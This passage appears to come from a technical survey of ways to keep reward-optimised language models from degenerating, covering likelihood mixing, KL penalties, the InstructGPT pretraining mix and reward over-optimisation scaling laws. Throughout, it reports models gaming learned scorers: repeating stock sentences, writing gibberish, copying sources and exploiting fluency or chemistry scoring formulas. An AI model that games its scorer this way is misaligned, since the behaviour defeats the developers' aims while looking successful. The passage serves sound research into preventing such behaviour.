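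The mixed loss gave up some of the gain in BLEURT. For comparison, the researchers looked at score-only training early on, before the collapse. At that stage BLEURT, COMET and UniTE had all risen more than they did under the mixed loss, though BLEU and BERTScore had fallen. The reduction should therefore be measured from this early peak rather than from the full 15% rise, which came from the model that wrote hotel reviews. A developer who cared only about COMET might reasonably prefer to train on the score alone and stop in time, but would need a second metric good enough to show when to stop.

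The second repair left out the likelihood term and combined two scorers. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore raised COMET and UniTE and kept the word-level metrics close to where they had been. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5% without lowering the word-level metrics. A bad sentence then had to score well on both scorers, and the hotel review apparently did not.

To check that the stock sentences had gone, the researchers computed the entropy of the outputs, which is low when the same sentence recurs often. The human references and the outputs from both combinations of scorers had an entropy of 11.55. This is the highest possible value for 3,003 sentences (log₂ 3,003), so virtually every sentence in each set was different. The model trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58, the same as if it chose equally often among about 96 sentences.

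These repairs are good according to automatic metrics, but the experiment has no human ratings. Metrics built on the same pretrained model also tend to move together. COMET and UniTE share one, so a rise in both is weaker evidence of improvement than a rise in two independent metrics would be. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't reveal a flaw shared by all the metrics.

### How much a bad text costs

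A small calculation shows what reference-text likelihood can and can't prevent. Suppose the model already predicts the reference texts as well as it can, and one bad text that never occurs among them scores Δ higher than the model's usual outputs. Now suppose the model produces the bad text with probability ε and otherwise writes as before.

Every reference text is now slightly less likely, by a factor of 1 − ε. Its negative log-likelihood therefore rises by −log(1 − ε). The average score rises by εΔ. The combined loss changes by

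$$J(\varepsilon) = -\log(1-\varepsilon) \;-\; \lambda \Delta\, \varepsilon$$

The derivative is $1/(1-\varepsilon) - \lambda\Delta$. At ε = 0 this equals 1 − λΔ, so when λΔ is 1 or less, the first bad output already costs at least as much as it gains, and the best ε is zero. Above that threshold the loss is lowest at

$$\varepsilon^* = 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda\Delta}$$

With λ = 1 and Δ = 4, the best ε is 0.75, so three quarters of the outputs are the bad text. The likelihood term rises by log 4, or 1.39 nats, and the score term falls by 3, so the combined loss falls by 1.61.

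The next table adds perplexity on held-out human text, the measure developers usually check. It assumes texts of 200 tokens and an initial perplexity of 20.

| λΔ | Best share of bad text | Likelihood cost per text | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 nats | 20.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.69 nats | 20.07 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.39 nats | 20.14 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.30 nats | 20.23 |
| 100 | 99% | 4.61 nats | 20.47 |

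A model can write junk 99% of the time and still have a perplexity that looks good, because it is penalized only once per text. The penalty comes at the first token where the human text differs from the junk, since the model has put some of its probability on the junk token. It predicts every later token as well as before.

The formula doesn't account for the quality of the bad text, so a slightly clumsy sentence and complete gibberish get the same penalty if they score the same. The penalty grows without limit as ε approaches 1, so the model never entirely loses the ability to write normally, but likelihood on reference text does little to stop it from also writing badly.

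The BLEURT repair fits this account fairly well. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, so Δ is less than 1. At λ = 0.67, λΔ therefore stays under the threshold for any bad sentence. At λ = 1.5, Δ would have to exceed 0.67 to cross it, which is far larger than the 15% rise in the experiment. This match assumes that the next-token loss is summed over the sentence. If the loss were averaged per token, the penalty for a bad sentence would be divided by the sentence length, and the threshold would be easier to cross by the same factor.

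The summariser fits the formula less well. Its λ was 624, and score-only summaries scored about 0.036 higher in ROUGE-L on average than likelihood-only ones, which makes λΔ about 22. By the formula, a model that wrote score-only summaries 96% of the time would have had a lower combined loss than the likelihood-only model. Yet the mixed model's summaries were the most readable. ROUGE on the test set is only a rough stand-in for the score during training, but the gap between the formula and the result is wide. Most likely, training ended well short of the minimum, because it started from a good likelihood-trained model and policy gradient moves slowly toward outputs that the model rarely samples. If so, short training may explain some of the benefit that Paulus and colleagues credited to the likelihood term, and a longer run at the same weight could have turned out worse.

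### The pretraining mix in InstructGPT

OpenAI used reference text for a different purpose when it trained InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives the full objective, which training maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

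The first average contains the reward model's score and a KL penalty. The second is the average log-likelihood of texts $z$ drawn at random from the training data of GPT-3, the base model. These texts are mostly ordinary web pages and aren't answers to the prompts. OpenAI set γ to 27.8, so one nat of log-likelihood counted as much as 27.8 points of score.

In each episode, the model sampled an output and the reward model scored it. The program also processed eight pretraining texts per episode, or about two million over a run of 256,000 episodes. Using eight texts was a compromise that doubled the training time. With four, the loss on pretraining text still often rose during training. Using 32 gave better human ratings in preliminary experiments but took several times as long.

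The mix repaired skills that score training had damaged. These are results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few solved examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Score and KL penalty | With pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
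| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

When the prompt had no solved examples, the mix only partly reversed the decline. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.53 in this setting. Training on the learned score lowered this to 13.08, and the mix raised it only to 15.23. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations, without a learned score, also lowered GPT-3's result to 15.79, so the reward model wasn't the only cause of the decline.

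The paper's Appendix E varies the coefficient γ using a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. A γ of 20 or more was enough to recover the lost performance, though a larger γ also lowered the score from the reward model. Raising the KL coefficient to 100 times the default, with no pretraining text, didn't recover the lost performance. Doubling the length of training undid some of the recovery. Even with pretraining text mixed in, results on DROP and SQuADv2 fell slightly below GPT-3's.

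None of this shows that the mix made the answers better. Human ratings barely changed with γ, and they were poor when OpenAI removed the KL penalty and kept the mix. The reason may be that the calculation above assumed the reference texts and the model's outputs respond to the same prompts, so that any probability given to a bad output is taken from a human text. Web pages and customer requests look quite different, and a model can behave differently on each. It could give every customer the same bad answer and still predict web pages almost as well as before. Training on web text preserves what the model can do with web-like input. The SQuADv2 and DROP prompts, which contain a passage followed by questions and answers, are closer to that kind of input than to a chat.

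Alibaba's developers used a similar mix for their first Qwen chat models in 2023. They warned that too large a coefficient seriously hinders learning from the reward model, while one that is too small does little to prevent the loss of skills. They also found that the mix needs far more pretraining data than score-training data. Unlike OpenAI, they found that the KL penalty alone, with their reward model, was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, and only code and mathematics needed further help. So a developer can't safely copy γ, or even the decision to use a mix, from another project.

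Mixing in pretraining text also made OpenAI's training more stable, as Google had wanted in 2016, and less sensitive to the learning rate. Without the mix, every run of the two smaller models with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged, meaning that training broke down.

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) gives a cleaner example of this stabilising effect. It trains a model so that the average numerical features of its outputs match those of the reference texts. Lowering a setting α from 1 to 0 shifts the loss from this matching toward rewarding each output for its similarity to the reference average, so at α = 0 the loss is a pure score term. When the loss also included next-token loss at a weight of 0.1, the model's next-token loss fell about equally fast at α = 0, 0.5 and 1. Without that extra term, next-token loss diverged at α = 0 and 0.5 but kept falling at α = 1, where the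 model had to match the average and couldn't gain by overshooting it.

### What the reference text teaches

A likelihood term pushes the model toward the reference text, including its faults. In InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered 31.2% of the questions truthfully. Score training with a KL penalty raised this to 54.6%, but adding the pretraining mix lowered it to 29.7%. For the largest model, the mix caused a much smaller drop, from 75.5% to 71.2%. A small model that continues training on web pages may also retain the many misconceptions they contain.

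The problem is worse when a developer fine-tunes on text for a narrow purpose and the text itself erodes good behaviour. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation by reversing the usual roles of likelihood and the score. The main loss is supervised fine-tuning, the next-token loss on examples of the new task. The score term is the safeguard, using policy gradient to bring in an outside signal about whether the model's outputs are harmful or made up.

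Bhatt and colleagues use a gate to set the balance separately for each example, instead of using a single λ. Where the model already behaves well, training is ordinary imitation. Where the example is uncertain or the behaviour is bad, the outside signal counts for more. For inputs where all the behaviour is bad, the model learns to abstain with a cautious reply. They report fewer harmful and invented outputs across several benchmarks, no drop in performance on the new task, and some resistance to later attempts to fine-tune the safeguards away.

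Setting the weight per example makes sense because a fixed λ affects prompts so unevenly. It also makes training depend more on the outside signal. If that signal comes from a learned scorer, the scorer's mistakes have the most effect on the examples where imitation is weighted least.

Fluency also depends on the source of the text. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) studied Norwegian Bokmål, which has few human-written examples of chatbot conversations. The common solution is to machine-translate English examples and train on those. They compared this with score training on the same prompts. Both models started from the same Norwegian language model, which had first been briefly trained to imitate 1,000 English conversations. The first model then trained on translated answers with next-token loss, while the second trained only on answers it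 had sampled itself, with another language model as the judge.

Five native speakers compared the results on 100 prompts, which took each of them 15 to 20 hours. The model trained on its own samples won 67.5% of the comparisons on fluency, counting a tie as half a win. About a third of the comparisons were ties, and the remaining difference came mostly from occasional phrases that sounded translated. Both models were far more fluent than the judge, which lost 91.8% of its comparisons with the model it had trained.

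To test more settings, Samuel and colleagues built an automatic fluency scorer. It agreed with the native speakers' clear verdicts 85.5% of the time, while an individual speaker agreed with the group's consensus 83.2% of the time. They used the scorer to compare models trained with eight different judges, whose own fluency ranged from 39 to 84 out of 100. The trained models all scored between 92 and 94, and their fluency had almost no correlation with the judge's (0.067). The judges' instructions covered correctness, safety and concision but didn't mention fluency.

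By contrast, even a small amount of translated text reduced fluency. When the researchers translated the 1,000 opening conversations into Norwegian and then ran the same score training, final fluency was 91.0, compared with 94.2 when those conversations stayed in English. Fluency varied with translation quality, from 85.7 after imitating answers from the best translation system to 68.2 with the weakest. Samuel and colleagues also cite Kunz, who found a similarly rapid loss of fluency after training on machine-translated Swedish.

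A developer who has only translated text may therefore do better without any reference-text likelihood. But in the Norwegian experiment, the score-trained model also had a KL penalty holding it near its fluent starting point, while the model that imitated translations had none. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on a model's own samples is safe on its own.

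## Divergence from a reference model

The KL penalty lowers the score of any output that the trained model produces more often than the reference model would. Likelihood on reference text does not directly penalize anything the model writes.

### The penalised score

One training step with a KL penalty has four parts:

1. The trained model samples an output $y$ for a prompt $x$.
2. The frozen scorer gives the output a score, $r(x,y)$.
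3. The program runs both the trained model and the reference model over the finished output and records the log-probability that each gives it.
4. The program subtracts β times the difference from the score and uses the result in the policy-gradient update.

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose an output scores 1.5 and has a log-probability of −40 under the trained model and −46 under the reference model. The difference is 6 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalised score is 0.9. If the trained model were less likely to produce the output than the reference model, the difference would be negative and the penalised score would be higher than the raw one. The average difference over many samples from the trained model estimates the KL divergence, which can't be negative.

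*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) describes the token-by-token form of the penalty and points out that the penalty makes the reward change during training. The same text with the same raw score receives a lower reward as the model produces it more often. The penalty also depends on the model's parameters, which adds a term to the gradient. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) show in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that this term averages to zero, so the program can treat the penalty as a constant when computing the gradient.

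Without a penalty for diverging from the reference model, the model that maximizes the score always writes the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and stress that a perfect scorer wouldn't prevent it. If one reply to a greeting is slightly better than all the others, a model trained to convergence on the score alone gives that reply every time. With the penalty, the reply loses its advantage as the model becomes more likely to give it.

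### The best possible model

Training has nothing left to gain when every output has the same penalised score. If one output still had a higher penalised score than the rest, the model could lower its loss by producing that output more often. At the optimum $\pi^*$, then, $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same constant for every $y$. Solving for $\pi^*$, with λ = 1/β, gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\lambda\, r(x,y)}$$

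where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formal derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out step by step, uses a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) + \mu = 0$$

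which is the same condition of equal penalised scores.

The combined loss of any model, good or bad, also has a simple relation to this optimum. Since $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \lambda r = \log \pi^* + \log Z$, the loss for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r] \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z$$

$Z$ does not depend on the trained model, so lowering the combined loss is the same as moving the model closer to $\pi^*$. Optimizing the score with a KL penalty therefore trains the model to imitate a particular target distribution.

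### The Bayesian reading

In their paper on Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the factor $e^{\lambda r}$ as the evidence from the scorer, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Training is then a case of variational inference, a standard technique for fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior that is too complicated to sample from directly.

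This reading gives λ a meaning when the scorer is a reward model. A lead of 1 point stands for odds of $e$ to 1 that a person prefers the first text. At λ = 1, the optimum takes the reference model's relative odds of the two texts and multiplies them by $e$. At λ = 10 it multiplies them by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, as if ten people had compared the texts independently and each had supplied the same evidence. Since all of that evidence comes from one reward model, this is probably far too much confidence. (Rescaling the scores changes the numbers, but the same point holds.)

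Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximising a score without the divergence leads to degeneration, while other methods that match a target distribution work well without maximising any score. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the method's success. The argument is convincing about collapse onto a few texts, but it doesn't help with an inaccurate scorer, because Bayes' rule applied to bad evidence gives a bad posterior. They acknowledge that learned scorers are only proxies, and that the Bayesian view so far offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

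### Three possible outputs

A small example shows how quickly bad evidence can win. Suppose the reference model has only three possible outputs for some prompt. An ordinary one has probability 0.899 and score 0, a good one has probability 0.1 and score 2, and a degenerate one has probability 0.001 and, because of an error in the scorer, score 10. The formula gives these optimal models:

| λ | Ordinary | Good | Degenerate | Average score | KL divergence |
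|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0 nats |
| 0.25 | 83.5% | 15.3% | 1.1% | 0.42 | 0.03 nats |
| 0.5 | 68.1% | 20.6% | 11.2% | 1.54 | 0.49 nats |
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 9.37 | 6.21 nats |

For λ = 0.5, the three probabilities are multiplied by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^5$, which gives 0.899, 0.272 and 0.148. Dividing each by their sum, 1.319, gives the shares in the table. The penalised score is then 0.55 for all three outputs, since the optimum requires equal scores.

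The probability of the good output peaks at about 21% near λ = 0.54. At higher weights, it falls as the degenerate output becomes more likely. Without the degenerate output, λ = 2 would raise the good one to 86%. A single scoring error on a text that the reference model writes once in a thousand tries therefore limits how much a developer can use the scorer's correct judgments.

A bad output takes over roughly when

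$$\lambda s > \log \frac{1}{p}$$

where $s$ is its lead in score over ordinary text and $p$ is its probability under the reference model. Here log 1,000 is 6.9, so the threshold is about λ = 0.69. (The degenerate output reaches half of the total slightly later, at 0.72.) The change is abrupt because the odds grow exponentially: each further 0.1 of λ multiplies the degenerate output's odds against the ordinary one by 2.7. If the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are rare but not rare enough, some texts may pass the threshold at any weight.

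The rule explains why a KL penalty usually works against gibberish. In the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the sentiment gibberish came from 24-token continuations and scored about 8. If the reference model gave each token a probability of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, the whole string would have a probability of $e^{-120}$. With a lead of 8 points, it would dominate the output only when λ reached about 15. The real threshold could be lower, because a language model gives a fairly high probability to a word that has just been repeated several times.

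But $p$ should include every text with the same flaw, so the penalty is weakest against flaws that the reference model already has. Any one long text is extremely improbable (50 tokens at a perplexity of 20 have a probability of about $e^{-150}$), while a flaw such as padding or flattery may occur in a large share of ordinary outputs. If the reference model pads 5% of its answers, log(1/p) is only 3, and at λ = 10 a lead of 0.3 points in score is enough for padded answers to become the majority.

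The formula also leaves some probability on outputs that the scorer correctly rates as bad. At λ = 1, an output that scores 5 points below ordinary text keeps about 0.7% of its original odds relative to that text. Actual training may leave more. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that policy gradient directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it. They trained a small model to complete "This man is a" with two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the scorer. Standard methods cut the probability of offensive completions quickly at first, but reduced it little further once the model rarely sampled them.

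### What bad text costs under each form

The earlier calculation for reference-text likelihood had no term for how strange the bad text was. Suppose a model moves a share ε of its outputs to one bad text with a tiny reference probability $p$ and otherwise writes as before. The two forms of the likelihood term rise by

$$-\log(1-\varepsilon) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon \log\frac{\varepsilon}{p} + (1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon)$$

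respectively. For ε = 10% and $p = e^{-100}$, the cost is about 0.1 nats with reference-text likelihood and 9.7 nats with the KL penalty. The difference arises because the KL penalty also counts the roughly 100 nats of improbability each time the model writes the bad text.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general limit on the protection from likelihood when the reference texts are samples from the reference model. If the highest-scoring option leads every other by at least Δ, it takes at least a share 1 − ε of the outputs once

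$$\lambda\Delta \ge \frac{1-p}{\varepsilon}$$

As in the earlier calculation, a λΔ of 10 is enough for a bad text to make up 90% of the outputs, however small $p$ becomes. With the KL penalty, a text with a reference probability of $e^{-100}$ reaches the same share only when λΔ is about 102.

The KL penalty is weaker when the model stops producing some kinds of good text. As *ARMOR* (2026) explains, it penalises outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, but not the absence of valid outputs that the reference model would have produced. Suppose the reference model divides its answers equally among ten styles and the trained model keeps only one. The KL penalty rises by log 10, or 2.3 nats, which a gain of 0.23 points in score would offset at λ = 10. The log-likelihood of reference texts in all ten styles would fall to minus infinity, because the model would give nine tenths of them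 zero probability. This is a reason to use both the KL penalty and a likelihood term, in addition to the lost skills that led OpenAI to combine them in InstructGPT.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of narrowing to the score term. Maximising an average score pushes the model toward a few outputs, and the KL penalty only counteracts that push, so its coefficient needs careful tuning.

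The narrowing can also be worse than the formula for $\pi^*$ suggests, because a real network may not be able to represent $\pi^*$ exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, three of which are valid and score 1, while the other two score 0. The ideal model would keep the three valid outputs in their original proportions. One imperfect model nearly matches those proportions but gives an invalid output 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single valid output and gives an invalid one only 2% of the time. The combined loss favours the second imperfect model once λ exceeds about 16. A developer who raises λ to eliminate the last few errors may therefore get a model that repeats itself.

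Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues found that outputs became less varied when they trained the smallest GPT-2 model. Six of their tasks rewarded a single feature, such as the word "amazing", vocabulary about politics, or a positive rating from a sentiment classifier. Training on the score alone quickly produced the feature, but moved the model far from the original and made its outputs much less varied. Adding a KL penalty kept the model closer to the original, though diversity still fell and training was unstable. A third method, which fits the model to an explicit target distribution using the opposite direction of KL divergence, stayed closer to the original and kept the outputs varied. The comparison depends partly on the weight of the KL penalty, since a heavier penalty would have preserved more variety and presumably produced the feature less often.

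### Log-probability as a fluency reward

A simpler-looking way to keep text fluent is to reward outputs that a frozen language model finds probable. This isn't the same as a KL penalty, which has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)] \;-\; H(\pi_\theta)$$

The first part falls when the outputs become more probable under the reference model. The second, the entropy $H$, measures how varied the outputs are, and higher entropy lowers the KL divergence. Without the entropy term, the best model for each prompt writes only the text with the highest value of $\lambda r + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. If all candidates have the same score, this is the text most probable under the reference model.

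Adding the log-probability to the score while keeping the KL penalty still favours predictable text. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that if the reference log-probability is the whole score, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\lambda}$. In the three-output example at λ = 1, the ordinary output would rise from 89.9% to 98.8% and the good output would fall from 10% to 1.2%. But Tomihari and Sato found that such sharpening can improve accuracy on reasoning tasks, where a model's most probable solution is often right. The gains depended on how well the model's own log-probability matched the true reward.

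In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) compared rewards with and without the entropy term on melodies, represented as sequences of notes. The original model had learned from 30,000 songs, and 63% of the notes it generated were in excessively repeated runs. They trained it further on a score based on rules of music theory, with λ = 2. Training on the rules alone made the notes about as probable under the original model as random choices among its 38 options. Both the plain log-probability reward and the version with the full KL penalty kept the melodies closer to the original model and almost eliminated the repetition.

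Listeners preferred melodies from both versions to the original model's and rated the two about equally. This doesn't show that the entropy term is unnecessary, because the version without it learned a deterministic rule for choosing notes, and the researchers had to restore randomness by sampling from a softmax over its estimated values. The music rules also deducted 100 points for excessive repetition, which would have discouraged the most obvious kind of predictable melody.

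The researchers also used the KL version to design drug-like molecules, written as strings of characters. They added penalties for very short strings and long runs of carbon after finding that the model could exploit the scoring formula with such outputs. Even with these penalties, the molecules were simpler than the original model's and contained more carbon. One reason the researchers give is that carbon was already highly likely under the original model, so a penalty for diverging from that model did little to discourage it.

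Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) used log-probability as an explicit fluency score in *The Summary Loop*. They trained a news summariser without any example summaries, using two frozen models as scorers. The coverage score measured how well one model could fill in 15 missing keywords in the article with the help of the summary. The fluency score was the summary's log-probability under the other model, a GPT-2 further trained on news, rescaled to a range of roughly 0 to 1. Coverage had a weight of 5 and fluency a weight of 1.

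Such a scorer can give professional journalists' headlines very different fluency scores depending on their style and word choice. "Carlos Ghosn will appear in public for the first time since his arrest" scored 0.75, while "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap", which has a compressed style and less predictable words, scored 0.16.

During training, the summariser repeated phrases, stopped mid-sentence, and sometimes filled in one template for every article, such as "X talks with Y about the Z". Laban and colleagues added a 2-point penalty for each fault. The finished model's summaries averaged a fluency score of 0.627, slightly above the 0.612 for human summaries. Yet when the first author read 200 of the model's summaries without knowing which system had written them, 18% contained an ungrammatical sentence and 24% contained a factual error. One summary ended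 with "She was going to be awake. She is the same condition."

An older summariser trained on human examples had a fluency score of only 0.508, but just 7% of its summaries were ungrammatical and 11% inaccurate. It copied most of its text from the article in long stretches, which makes correct grammar easier. Still, the fluency score ranked the two systems in the wrong order for grammar. Laban and colleagues distinguish fluent text, meaning likely sequences of words, from grammatical text.

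In *Keep it Simple*, a later project on simplifying news articles, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) reduced the incentive to write ever more predictable text by giving full marks for language-model fluency once the new paragraph was as probable per token as the original. Without any fluency score, short fragments earned a high score for simplicity, and the paper's example of the resulting text includes "The space agency has. a stunning new panorama.. red planet." The researchers also warned that a model can learn to exploit a fixed fluency scorer, for instance by changing capital letters, so they added a second scorer, which they kept retraining to tell the model's paragraphs from real ones.

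### The OpenAI experiments of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep outputs where the reward model is valid and to encourage variety, as an entropy bonus would. In their story-writing tasks, the penalty was also part of the definition of success, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the story coherent and on topic.

The first test of the method used the frozen sentiment classifier in place of a person. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters wrote 24-token continuations of passages from novels, and a simulated labeler always picked the continuation that the classifier rated highest. Training the language model with a reward model learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices raised the classifier's score nearly as much as training it with the classifier directly.

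Because the true score was known in this test, the researchers could estimate the best possible trade-off between score and divergence. They sampled many continuations from the reference model, weighted each by $e^{\lambda r}$, and calculated the average score and divergence of the weighted set. Repeating this for different values of $\lambda$ traced the curve of optimal models. After 2 million training samples, the trained models were well below the curve, but longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only at modest divergences, because at 10 nats it takes on the order of 22,000 reference samples to find one typical output of the optimal model.

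The gap between the trained model and the optimum affects how to interpret any result at a fixed λ. A model partway through training can be worse than the optimum because its score is lower at the same divergence. It can also have higher true quality than the optimum, if the optimum exploits an error in the learned score that the model doesn't yet exploit.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues explain why an entropy bonus didn't fix the gibberish that appeared without the penalty. An entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference model gives every string the same probability, whether it is gibberish or good English, so the bonus can make the outputs more varied but can't make them English.

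For the tests with real people, Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter model and adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target, 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description. The reward models learned from 5,000 human choices. Three labelers then judged continuations of 1,024 passages, with these results by majority vote:

| Comparison | Sentiment | Description |
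|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the original model | 88% | 86% |
| Preferred to the model trained on the review classifier | 77% | not tested |
| Preferred to a model trained with 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |

The outputs stayed readable. In one passage, three people approach a police constable at a counter, and the sentiment model continues, "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them". The second row shows how much the choice of scorer matters even when a penalty keeps the text coherent. A classifier trained on product reviews was a poor guide to what people consider a positive story.

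Summarisation was less successful. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. A baseline that just copied the first three sentences beat the model in 60% of the news comparisons and 55% of the Reddit ones.

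Copying made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model made only supported statements in 29 news summaries and 26 Reddit summaries, compared with 6 of each for the original model. Starting score training from a model that had first imitated human summaries greatly reduced copying, but only 20 news summaries and 11 Reddit summaries were accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. They warn that evaluation by the same pool of labelers can show that a model has learned those people's habits, but not that the habits reflect what the researchers wanted.

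The KL penalty could do little to prevent this, because the reference model already copied regularly. It opened 10.4% of its news summaries with the first three words of the article, and score training raised this to 77.6%. If those rates were the same for every article, the change in openings alone would add only about 1.2 nats of divergence. At β = 0.1, the setting for news articles, that is a penalty of 0.12 points, or about an eighth of a standard deviation of the initial scores. Once a copied sentence has begun, the rest is usually easy to predict from the article, so continuing to copy adds little to the penalty.

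## Measured over-optimisation with and without the penalty

A KL penalty could protect true quality in two ways. It could stop the model at a moderate divergence, before exploiting the scorer's errors starts to lower quality, or it could lead the model to better text than training on the score alone would at the same divergence. If the penalty only stops the model, a developer could get the same result by training on the score alone and ending the run early, since that run also passes through moderate divergences.

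### The gold-scorer method

To tell these two effects apart, researchers need to measure true quality at many points in many training runs. Gao and colleagues measured it with a gold scorer, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

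They then optimised a language model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy scorer and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. The gold scorer did not directly influence this stage. They set the starting model's average score to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1, so a gold score of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation.

Gao and colleagues optimised the proxy score by reinforcement learning with PPO and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation against the scorer.

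In one example from the paper, a proxy scorer with 12 million parameters chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its top choice from 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity", with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold scorer is only a model of human judgment and can make errors like this one, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method can't detect. The method measures only how far optimisation separates the proxy from the gold scorer.

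### The two scaling laws

The divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. For reinforcement learning, the researchers estimated the divergence from samples. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the average gold score $R$:

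$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to the data, and each method has its own values. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient, which was zero in all the runs used to fit the second law.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero gives

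$$\log d = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1, \qquad R_{\max} = \beta d$$

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8, where log d is 1.5, d is about 4.5 and the divergence is about 20 nats.

| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nat | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 nats | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 nats | 1.79 |
| 7 | 49 nats | 1.55 |
| 10 | 100 nats | 0.79 |
| 12.2 | 148 nats | 0.00 |

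By 148 nats the model's gold score is no higher than when it started, although its proxy score is higher than ever. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping at 10 or 40 nats instead of 20 would lose only 5% to 8% of the best gain. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.3, the peak would move to about 106 nats and the gold score there would be 3.1.

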